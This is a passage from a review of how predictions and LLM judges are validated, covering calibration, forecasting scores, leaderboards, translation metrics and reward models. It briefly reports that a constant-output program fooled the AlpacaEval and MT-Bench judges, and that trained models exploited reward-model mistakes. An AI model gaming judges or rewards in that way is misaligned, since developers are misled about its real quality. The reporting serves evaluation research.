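Mortality still rose almost linearly with the score, with an r² of 0.95, which would look excellent in a validation report. But the gap between predicted and actual mortality widened as the score rose, so EuroSCORE had the wrong spread as well as an offset. Anyone who took the 20 percent cut-off literally would have refused surgery to people whose real risk was far lower.

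Surgeons and cardiologists had already approved these patients for surgery, and the patients they turned down might have died more often. The study argues that this made little difference, because about 89 percent of the patients the hospital reviewed went on to have surgery. European guidelines now recommend newer scores, including EuroSCORE II, according to *Surgical Mortality Risk Scores in Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation*.

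If the ranking is sound, recalibration can repair this kind of error. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* tested an American formula for predicting high blood pressure on 17,852 Norwegians. Its AUROC of about 0.79 was comparable to that of newly developed models, but it overestimated risk so much that its net benefit was negative at high thresholds. Net benefit counts the cases a formula catches and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by the harm they do. A negative value means treating nobody would have been better. A simple recalibration left the AUROC unchanged and brought the net benefit close to that of the best new model.

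Medical statisticians often describe the necessary correction with two numbers. CalibrationCurves, a software package for checking risk models, fits the equation

logit(observed probability) = α + ζ × logit(predicted probability)

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. A slope ζ below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. The package then fixes the slope at 1 and estimates the intercept again. A negative value means that the predicted risks are too high on average. The intercept is therefore a version of the offset on the log-odds scale, and the slope shows whether the predictions are too spread out or too close together.

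### A language model that predicts the news

A language model that answers yes/no questions with a probability is also a classifier, and its AUROC can hide the same errors. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to predict news events such as election results and tariff changes. For each question, the model read summaries of articles published before a certain date. The researchers tested it on 965 new questions and collected five forecasts for each.

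They trained five versions of the model, each with a different scoring rule as its reward. All five rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. For example, if an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

Proper scoring rules differ in which errors they penalize most. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50 percent. The Brier and spherical scores spread their penalties more evenly.

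| Reward | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.725 | 0.110 | 0.186 |
| Logarithmic | 0.741 | 0.043 | 0.165 |
| Brier | 0.751 | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Spherical | 0.735 | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.737 | 0.045 | 0.168 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.737 | 0.095 | 0.173 |

Expected calibration error sorts the forecasts into ten bins and averages the absolute gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. (Murphy's calibration error squares the gaps.) The two Beta versions have the same AUROC, but one misses the observed frequency by an average of 4.5 percentage points and the other by 9.5. Training with the logarithmic reward cut the average gap by 60 percent but raised the AUROC by only 0.016, so a developer who tracked only AUROC would have missed most of the improvement.

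### Murphy's parts on prediction-market questions

Researchers have begun to apply Murphy's decomposition to language-model forecasts. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) took 3,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. They gave four Claude models and two Qwen models only the question and asked for a probability. About half the questions had been settled by the end of 2024, so the Claude models might have read about the outcomes in training. The rest were settled after June 2025.

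On the later questions, the Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216, so their advantage was small. The larger Qwen model scored 0.210 and the smaller one 0.234, which is worse than the constant forecast. The study breaks down the scores of one model, "Opus", without specifying the version. The model's score on the later questions suggests it is Opus 4.6.

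| | Settled by end of 2024 | Settled after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variance | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |
| Improvement on the constant forecast | 0.026 | 0.022 |

Opus had a better Brier score on the later questions, which were about events it mostly could not have read about. But the outcome variance was lower for those questions, which makes a good score easier to get. Compared with the constant forecast, Opus did about equally well in both periods. On the older questions it was better at telling likely events from unlikely ones (resolution), but its probabilities were less well calibrated. Calibration error cancelled almost half of its resolution on the older questions and about a third on the later ones. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap for both resolution and calibration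 error, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

A prediction market is a harder benchmark than a constant forecast, because its prices already reflect what many bettors know. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a system that compares AI agents' forecasts with Polymarket prices. An agent's edge is the market's Brier score minus its own. The outcome variance is the same for both and cancels, which leaves

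edge = (agent's resolution − market's resolution) − (agent's calibration error − market's calibration error)

Suppose the market has a resolution of 0.060 and no calibration error. An agent with a resolution of 0.070 has information that the bettors lack, but a calibration error of 0.010 would cancel its advantage. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect prices in busy markets to be nearly calibrated already. If they are right, an agent has little room to improve on the market's calibration but can still lose a lot if its own is worse.

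They illustrate this with simulated forecasts. The simulated agents are named after real models, but the numbers do not measure those models. The market's Brier score was 0.1995, and three of the agents did slightly better. Two of them, with scores of 0.1945 and 0.1960, did so in different ways. The first had more resolution than the market (0.0653 against 0.0581) but also more calibration error (0.0107 against 0.0079). The second had almost the same resolution as the market (0.0587) and less calibration error (0.0051). If these agents were real, recalibration would be worth trying on the first, while the second would need better information.

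The simulation also shows how much data such a diagnosis needs. Each agent made about 350 forecasts, which went into ten bins. In a sample of that size, even a perfectly calibrated agent would show a calibration error of about 0.005, so chance could account for much of the difference between the two agents. Neither agent's edge over the market was statistically significant.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive the number of questions required. If b is the market price, p is the agent's forecast and q is the true probability, the variance of the edge on one question is

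4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

Detecting an edge of 0.02 with 80 percent probability requires about 350 questions if outcomes are balanced and forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 points. Detecting an edge of 0.005, roughly the size of the first agent's, requires about 5,600.

### Parts that do not add up

Murphy's formula is also useful for checking published figures. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, gave four models 1,300 Polymarket questions settled in 2023 and 2024 and asked them to use any memory they had of the outcome. The last column below shows the resolution calculated from the other published figures using the formula.

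| Model | Brier score | Outcome variance | Calibration error | Published resolution | Required resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.102 | 0.211 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.141 | 0.211 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.088 | 0.211 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.131 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.082 | 0.213 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.139 |

The published parts would give Opus a Brier score of 0.218, slightly worse than a constant forecast, but its actual score was 0.102. Differences between forecasts in the same bin could not explain a gap this large with any normal number of bins, so the published resolutions are probably wrong.

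If the calibration errors are correct, the models differed more in resolution than in calibration, and Sonnet was the weakest on both. The comparison is not exact, because GPT-5.5's figures cover 993 questions and the others' cover 1,150. The implied resolutions are two to three times the 0.048 that Opus achieved on the older questions in Li and colleagues' study. The prompts may explain some of that difference, since only Bhaskara and colleagues told the models to rely on memory. These scores measure recall, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would predict new events.

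### Bias, information and noise

Murphy's and Yates's formulas describe a set of forecasts without assuming anything about how the forecaster produced them. In 2021 Ville Satopää, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues proposed the bias–information–noise (BIN) model, which does make such assumptions, to separate what a forecaster knows from what merely makes the forecasts vary.

The model gives every event a hidden number, Z*, which follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The event happens if Z* is positive. The forecaster doesn't see Z* but receives a signal, Z, which also follows a normal distribution. Three quantities describe the signal:

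- Bias (μ) is the average of Z minus the average of Z*.
- Information (γ) is the covariance of Z with Z*, which lies between 0 and 1.
- Noise (δ) is the variance of Z in excess of γ.

The forecaster takes the signal at face value, as if it contained no bias or noise, and states the probability

p = Φ(Z/√(1 − γ))

where Φ converts a value from a standard normal distribution into the probability of a lower one. Suppose half of all events happen. The first forecaster in this table has no bias or noise, and each of the others differs from the first in one respect.

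| Forecaster | μ | γ | δ | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.83 |
| Biased | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.83 |
| Less informed | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.73 |
| Noisy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.211 | 0.76 |

The last three forecasters have almost the same Brier score but need different remedies. The biased forecaster gives an average probability of 69 percent to events that happen half the time, and subtracting a constant from the signal would fix that. Averaging several forecasts would help the noisy one if its noise differed from one forecast to the next. The less informed one needs more information about the events. Compared with the reference, AUROC is lower for the less informed and noisy forecasters but the same for the biased one.

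Noise in this model is a narrower concept than Yates's scatter. The reference forecaster has no noise, yet its forecasts have a scatter of 0.056, because a forecaster with incomplete information gives different probabilities to events that turn out the same way.

Turtel and colleagues used the BIN model to compare their trained forecasters with the original model. The versions trained on the logarithmic score and the Brier score had nearly equal Brier scores, 0.1653 and 0.1648. The table shows how much each source contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the original model's Brier score.

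| Source of improvement | Logarithmic reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| Less bias | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Less noise | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| More information | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Both versions gained most from reducing bias. The rest of the gain came mainly from less noise in the logarithmic version and from more information in the Brier version. Turtel and colleagues suggest that users who can average repeated forecasts may accept a noisier forecaster, while those who act on a single forecast may prefer less noise.

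These percentages are estimates that assume the hidden quantities are normally distributed. They add up to the improvement that the fitted model implies, about 10 percent, while the actual improvement was about 11 percent for both versions. Because training also involves chance, Turtel and colleagues repeated it three times with each of the two rewards. The Brier versions again had more information and more noise than the logarithmic ones.

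The average AUROC over the three repetitions, however, was 0.7395 for both rewards, which suggests a simpler explanation: the Brier versions may partly be more extreme versions of the logarithmic ones. If the reference forecaster consistently exaggerated, multiplying Z/√(1 − γ) by 1.5 before converting it into a probability, its ranking of events would not change. But the BIN model would estimate its information at 0.64 instead of 0.5 and its noise at 0.18, even though it had no new information and its errors were not random. The Brier versions were also worse calibrated, with an average expected calibration error of 0.066 against 0.043.

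Exaggeration probably doesn't explain all of the Brier version's extra noise. In the main experiment, taking the median of five forecasts raised the AUROC from 0.751 to 0.771 for the Brier version and from 0.741 to 0.752 for the logarithmic one. Combining forecasts would not reduce a consistent exaggeration, so at least some of the extra noise seems to vary from run to run.

### Judges of quality have no event to predict

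The evidence from patients and prediction markets applies to judges of essay quality only by analogy, because no later event shows what mark an essay should have received. The algebra is the same for any two columns of numbers, so a judge, like a risk formula, can have a high AUROC or correlation despite an offset. But EuroSCORE overstated the risk of death by a factor of three in its highest group, and we can't infer from that how far a judge's marks are from the right ones.

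A judge's offset from a panel of graders is a difference between two sets of opinions. An offset measured against real events can also depend on human judgment, because someone has to define what counts as an event. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* compared heart-risk formulas under three definitions of a cardiovascular event. One formula slightly overestimated men's risk under two of the definitions and underestimated it under the third. But once doctors have agreed on a definition, they can count the events, whereas graders who agree on a rubric may still give the same essay different marks.

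Bhaskara and colleagues faced a similar problem with 1,350 questions that were still open, so they measured the squared distance between each model's forecast and the market price. A model that forecast more accurately than the market would score worse than one that copied the price. Comparing a judge with human graders has the same drawback, because a judge that flags a mistake the graders missed will appear to be wrong. Once the market questions resolve, though, the forecasts and prices can be compared with the outcomes.

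Some judges make predictions that developers can test against real events. If a judge gives a program a 70 percent chance of passing a set of hidden tests, developers can run the tests and check the judge's calibration as they would a weather forecaster's.

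## Pairwise verdicts in use: leaderboards and reward models

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no test that can settle whether the answer is good, so developers rely heavily on preferences. A person or an LLM judge compares two answers and picks one. Developers use these picks to rank models on a leaderboard or to train a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training.

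### From wins to ratings

Many leaderboards convert wins into ratings on the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess players:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with one unit of θ equal to about 174 Elo points. If system A beats system B in 75 percent of comparisons, its odds of winning are three to one and its rating is 191 points higher (400 × log₁₀ 3). If B beats C equally often, the model predicts that A has odds of nine to one against C and will win 90 percent of comparisons, even if nobody has compared the two.

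A leaderboard's operators can adjust the ratings after every vote, as in chess, or fit them all at once. Fitting means finding the ratings that make the recorded verdicts most probable. With these ratings, each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so the operators have to choose the zero point.

The top system on a leaderboard may therefore not be good enough to use. A high rating also doesn't guarantee that a model does a particular job well. For example, Jain and colleagues found that some models with high Elo ratings were poor at rejecting bad answers.

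Some leaderboards instead report each system's win rate against one fixed opponent. A win rate of 50 percent then means that a system is as good as that opponent, however good or bad that opponent is. If the operators switch to a stronger opponent, every win rate falls even though no system has changed.

An imperfect judge shrinks the gaps between ratings, just as it shrinks differences in pass rates. If a judge picks the answer that people prefer 80 percent of the time, regardless of which systems it compares, a true win rate of 75 percent becomes 65 percent and the rating gap falls from 191 points to 108. The correction that Lee and colleagues apply to pass rates would recover the true gap if the judge's error rates were known.

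### Why system averages correlate so well

Developers usually validate an automatic leaderboard by correlating its results with those of a human leaderboard, using one data point per system. This correlation can be very high even if the judge is unreliable on single answers.

Suppose human scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 2, and the systems' average human scores have a standard deviation of 1. The judge adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to every score, so its scatter is 4. Over single answers, its correlation with the human scores is

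r = √[4 / (4 + 4)] = 0.71

If the scores follow a normal distribution, a judge with this correlation puts one pair of answers in four in the wrong order. Now average 500 answers from each system. The scatter falls to 4/500 = 0.008, but the variance between systems is still 1:

r = √[1 / (1 + 0.008)] = 0.996

At this correlation, only about one pair of systems in 35 would be in the wrong order. Averaging therefore makes a noisy judge tolerable for ranking systems, but only if the systems are far apart. If their averages had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, as they might on a leaderboard of top models, the correlation would be 0.75.

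Averaging doesn't remove an offset that favours one system. Suppose the board has 20 systems and the judge gives an extra half point to every answer from a system in the middle. That system would climb about four places, but the correlation between the judge's averages and the human ones would fall only from 0.996 to 0.990. With 5,000 answers per system, the correlation would be 0.994 and the system would still rank about four places too high. The correlation over single answers would stay at 0.71 in every case.

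### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval was a popular automatic leaderboard whose developers defended it with this kind of correlation. It used 805 instructions typical of what people asked an early chatbot. The model under test answered each one, and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compared that answer with a baseline answer it had written itself. The judge returned a probability that the model's answer was better, and the average of these probabilities was the model's win rate.

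The judge favoured long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the effect by changing one line of GPT-4 Turbo's prompt. The model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9 percent when it was told to be concise and 64.3 percent when told to give as much detail as possible.

To correct for length, they fitted a model of the judge's preferences with three parts:

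P(new answer preferred) = σ(system term + length term + instruction term)

The system term is the difference between two Bradley–Terry ratings. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when that difference is large. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the 805 instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent across the three prompts.

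Dubois and colleagues then compared the leaderboard with Chatbot Arena, using the 38 models that appeared on both. The correction raised Spearman's correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The corrected figure was the highest they knew of for any automatic benchmark. They chose a rank correlation because win rates aren't linearly related to Elo ratings.

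The uncorrected win rates already had a correlation of 0.94, but correcting for length still changed some of them substantially. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0 to 40.4 percent, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8 to 30.2 percent and climbed 20 places. If the corrected figures are closer to the truth, the judge had been roughly halving this GPT-4 version's win rate because its answers were short. Some sensitivity to length remained after the correction. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23 and 29 percent depending on the requested length.

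Later in 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested AlpacaEval with a program that ignored the instruction and always returned the same text. People would never prefer such an answer. The program got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent, while the best verified model at the time had 57.5 percent. The length correction raised the program's win rate from 76.9 percent because its text was short. The same approach scored 9.55 out of ten on MT-Bench, where the best verified model had 8.96.

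The correlation of 0.98 was accurate for the 38 models, whose outputs were all attempts to answer the question. Adding the program, which the judge would rank first and people would rank last, would lower Spearman's correlation from 0.98 to about 0.83. That is still above the cut-off of 0.80 that Han and colleagues set for their judges, even though a program that cannot answer anything would be at the top of the leaderboard.

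The judge in these tests was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, so the result doesn't show how easily a current model could be fooled. Researchers kept using the benchmark. A year later, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a study of training methods, used AlpacaEval win rates as evidence of quality.

### Machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have compared automatic metrics with human ratings for much longer. Since 2007 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run an annual competition in which metrics score the output of many translation systems. Its organisers first ranked the metrics by Spearman's correlation with human scores. They switched to Pearson's in 2014 because Spearman's penalised a metric heavily for reversing two systems that were almost equally good.

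Pearson's correlation had a different weakness, which was that a few very bad systems could produce a high correlation on their own. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found this in *Tangled up in BLEU* when they re-examined the 2019 results. They marked a system as an outlier if its human score was more than 2.5 robust standard deviations from the median, and recomputed the correlations without the outliers. The table shows three metrics for English–German. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, ESIM is a trained neural network, and YiSi-2 compares the translation directly with the source text.

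| Metric | All 22 systems | Without two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2 could only identify a terrible system. Outliers can also lower a metric's correlation. For Gujarati–English, removing one outlier raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97, because BLEU had scored that system too high. Mathur and colleagues warn against reporting only the correlation without outliers in such cases, since the outlier reveals a real fault in the metric.

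Correlations over a handful of systems were no more trustworthy. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 over the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 over the top four. Mathur and colleagues found no consistent pattern of metrics failing on the best systems, as earlier work had suggested they do. They suspected that the samples were too small and the systems too close together.

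From 2021 to 2023, WMT instead used pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do. An outlier has limited influence on this measure, because one system among 22 appears in only 21 of the 231 pairs and a large gap counts no more than a small one. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is Kendall's τ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, (τ + 1)/2, so random ordering scores about 0.5.

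Pairwise accuracy brings back the problem with near-equal systems, because it demands an order even when people can't tell two systems apart. In 2024 WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy, according to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026). For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human scores gives a p-value, which is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse and 0.5 if there is no difference. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second p-value, and the metric earns

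1 − |p_human − p_metric|

for that pair. If people see no difference (0.5) and the metric is sure that the first system is better (0.02), it earns 0.52. If both are nearly sure (0.02 and 0.04), it earns 0.98. The measure therefore penalises false confidence, but it still ignores any offset that all systems share.

For single passages, which WMT calls segments, the organisers compare translations of the same source text and give metrics credit for correctly predicting ties. Many metrics produce scores with several decimals, which almost never tie, so the method sets a threshold for each metric and counts smaller score differences as ties.

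*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both levels. The table gives averages over 14 language pairs. chrF compares short character sequences with a reference translation, YiSi-1 compares meaning with a reference, and COMET-22 is a neural network trained on human ratings. The last row is a control that is given only the source text, not the translation. The final column leaves out translation systems that their developers may have tuned to score well on automatic metrics.

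| Metric or judge | Segments | Systems | Systems, without tuned ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.489 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Claude 4 | 0.352 | 0.833 | 0.834 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.558 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Source text only | 0.193 | 0.509 | 0.495 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 ranked systems better than the older metrics did, but ranked single translations worse. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by the older metrics' success and could not fully explain it. One would expect this reversal if the language models' scores had more scatter, which averaging removes, but less bias towards particular systems.

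COMET-22, for example, overrates translation systems whose developers used COMET or a similar metric to train them or to choose the best of several candidate translations. Averaging over more text doesn't correct this. Removing those systems raised COMET-22's score by 0.06 and barely changed GPT-4.1's. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gives a similar warning. It is an automatic ranking that the translation competition's organisers intended to replace with human ratings.

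A judge that ranked systems well could also fail to recognise very bad translations. Some systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, and human annotators scored these translations below 10 out of 100. Lavie and colleagues set each metric's threshold to maximise its F1 in detecting these failures. For Bhojpuri, a second human annotator scored 78 percent, Claude 4 scored 61 and GPT-4.1 scored 39. For Egyptian Arabic, the second annotator scored 98 percent and Claude 4 scored 77, just above the 76 percent of the control that had no access to the translations.

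WMT (2026) added a task closer to everyday use, in which systems must decide whether a translation is error-free and can be published without a human check. The organisers rank entries by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's correlation for two yes/no variables. Like Youden's J, it can be the same for a lenient judge and a strict one. If half of all translations are error-free, a lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a coefficient of 0.61, and so does a strict judge with those two figures reversed. But a quarter of the translations that the lenient judge approves for publication contain errors, compared with an eighth for the strict judge.

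### Reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, then train a language model to produce answers with high rewards. The reward model usually learns by minimising

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

where r is the reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, so the training data determine only differences between rewards for the same prompt. Developers choose between reward models mainly by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward.

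Only the order of the rewards matters in best-of-N sampling, a common use of reward models. A language model writes several answers and the user receives the one with the highest reward, so a reward model with perfect accuracy always picks the best answer. Accuracy on the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) predicted how well reward models did at best-of-N sampling.

Training also depends on the distances between rewards. In the usual methods, an answer becomes more likely if its reward is above the average for that prompt and less likely if it is below. An offset cancels because it shifts the reward and the average equally, but the spread of the rewards still affects training. Suppose a language model is equally likely to give either of two answers. If their rewards are 1 and 0, each is 0.5 from the average. If their rewards are 0.51 and 0.50, each is 0.005 from the average, so the push towards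 the better answer is a hundred times weaker, although the accuracy is perfect in both cases.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards for the answers that the language model is likely to write. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

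(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so making the variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong can produce fast improvement if it gives one good answer a much higher reward than all the others.

They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true human preferences. They trained five reward models on its verdicts, using different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from other models. A sixth was ArmoRM with its rewards moved closer together but kept in the same order. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that the differences in variance below are not just differences in units.

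| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| ArmoRM (the "truth") | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version improved Pythia much more slowly than less accurate reward models did, even as scored by ArmoRM. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM. Across the six reward models, the improvement after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

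The negative correlation comes from only six reward models and depends heavily on the squeezed one, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. Accuracy also mattered more as training went on. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall, because the language model learned to exploit their mistakes. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own reward but not in ArmoRM's, because the high-variance model was inaccurate.

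The best reward model in that experiment also depended on which language model it was training, since a reward model may separate one language model's answers better than another's. *RewardBench 2* likewise found that results in RLHF depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family. A leaderboard with a single ranking of reward models can't reflect these differences.

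GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division undoes any squeezing of the rewards, but it stretches the noise as well. Suppose real differences in quality contribute 0.01 to the variance of the rewards for one prompt and 1 for another, and noise contributes 0.04 for both. After the division, both prompts have equal weight in training, but noise makes up 80 percent of the variance for the first and 4 percent for the second. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related result, that the minimum error in the estimated direction of training is inversely proportional to the reward variance. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, leaving out the division improved both quality and diversity when the rewards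 came from a noisy reward model.

Noise in the rewards can nevertheless help training. *ReDit* (2025), which builds on the work of Razin and colleagues, studies tasks where the reward takes only a few values, such as right or wrong. If every sampled answer gets the same reward, the language model learns nothing from that prompt. Adding zero-mean random noise to the rewards made training faster. The same noise would lower the rewards' correlation with human judgments.

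*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, examines which mistakes by a reward model do harm. It gives an example with one excellent answer (a true reward of 1), one mediocre answer (0.8) and many bad ones (−1). If the language model starts out much more likely to write the mediocre answer than the excellent one, training on the true rewards makes the mediocre answer almost certain and then stalls. Wrongly giving the mediocre answer −1 lets the model move directly to the excellent one. Other mistakes hardly matter, such as errors on answers that the language model almost never writes.

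They then trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the gains with the reward models' accuracy. They also tried a revised accuracy measure that doesn't count a mistake if the wrongly favoured answer still scores below the language model's average. The revised measure usually predicted the gains better, but Spearman's correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, chance alone could move such a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction, so the test doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant. But it gives developers little reason to expect the most accurate reward model to be the best for training.

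Accuracy figures also go out of date as the language model is trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review by statisticians, points out that a reward model's test pairs come from one distribution of answers and that training moves the language model towards another. Training favours answers with high rewards, including those rewarded by mistake, and the original test pairs may contain few such answers. Razin and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on answers from the language model that is about to be trained, which was Pythia in their experiment. Of the five reward models, the one trained only on other models' answers was the most accurate on other models' answers (76 percent) and the least accurate on Pythia's (59 percent).

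## Validation practice: what studies report and what older fields require

Most papers that use an LLM judge do not report comparing its judgments with people's. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of 3,334 papers on text generation, 679 used an LLM judge, and 254 of those (37 percent) compared it with human judgments. In 2025, 46 percent of the papers used a judge and 16 percent validated one.

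Another 179 papers used both human raters and a judge but never compared the two, so a lack of human ratings doesn't explain the whole gap. In three-quarters of these papers, the raters and the judge used at least one of the same criteria, so a comparison was probably feasible.

These counts are approximate because two human readers agreed only 76 percent of the time on whether a paper contained a comparison. Yang and colleagues also don't count how many papers used each measure. In their checklist, they tell researchers to report "appropriate correlation or agreement metrics" but don't mention the judge's average level.

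*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts the measures used in 49 studies, 13 of which involved no human experts. Kappa appeared in 13 studies, Pearson's or Spearman's correlation in 11, Kendall's in five and an intraclass correlation in four. None of these measures gives the size or direction of an offset. No study checked whether the judge's evaluations stayed stable over time.

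### A closer look at some validations

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested whether chatbots give worse answers when a question mentions a disability. It paired questions such as "How do I plan for an emergency fund?" with versions that add a disability, such as a speech impairment. Qwen2.5-72B scored both answers out of ten. The main result is the share of pairs in which the answer to the disability version scored at least 5 percent lower, which ranged from 23 to 57 percent across 21 models.

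Three annotators scored 1,200 answers to validate the judge. Spearman correlations between three candidate judges and the human scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.86, and the paper treats values above 0.75 as confirming the judges' reliability. An appendix adds weighted kappas of 0.80 to 0.87. The kappas are better evidence because a large offset would have lowered them, but a moderate offset is still possible. If the kappa used quadratic weights, it equals Lin's concordance, and Qwen's 0.85 could result from a Pearson correlation of 0.90 and an offset of a third of a standard deviation.

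Neither measure tests the paper's comparison. A judge that was half a point harsher than people on answers about disability, and accurate on the others, would create a gap where none existed. The annotators scored both kinds of answer, so Panda and colleagues could have calculated a separate offset for each without collecting more labels.

Scatter also affects the main result, because that result counts only falls in score. If two answers are equally good and the judge gives each a 7 or an 8 at random, the second will score lower in a quarter of the pairs. The paper's tests of average scores avoid this problem, and they show significantly lower averages for the answers about disability in all 21 models.

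The correlations may also describe averages over groups of answers, which usually correlate more highly than single answers do. With 1,200 answers, a correlation of 0.86 would have a p-value far below the paper's 0.008. The three published p-values would fit samples of about 8 to 11.

Four papers from 2026 show the range of practice, although they are not a representative sample. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* reports Spearman correlations of 0.56 and 0.42 for two criteria, based on 198 outputs. The judge agreed with the human average better than people agreed with each other, which the paper correctly suggests is probably due to averaging.

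*AuthTrace* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.78 on 200 answers scored by one annotator. It also reports that the disagreements do not systematically favour any system, which is the right thing to check before ranking systems. But 200 answers divided among several systems are enough to detect only large differences in offset.

In *SciIntBench* (2026), two judges had kappas of 0.86 and 0.87 with the majority of three annotators on about 1,000 responses. Their kappa with each other was 0.94 on a larger set, which suggests that they share many errors. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns reviewers that high agreement between models is not evidence that they are right.

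The most informative of the four is *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), which prints the full table of judge labels against human labels for 521 bibliography fields. The judge and the human agreed on 80 percent of them. The judge used the label F 158 times and the human 112 times, while the judge used the milder P ("partial match") 265 times and the human 312. The paper reports that the judge was harsher than the human, and that substituting the human labels changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. The judge handled only 6 percent of all fields, because exact matching settled the rest.

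### Automated essay scoring

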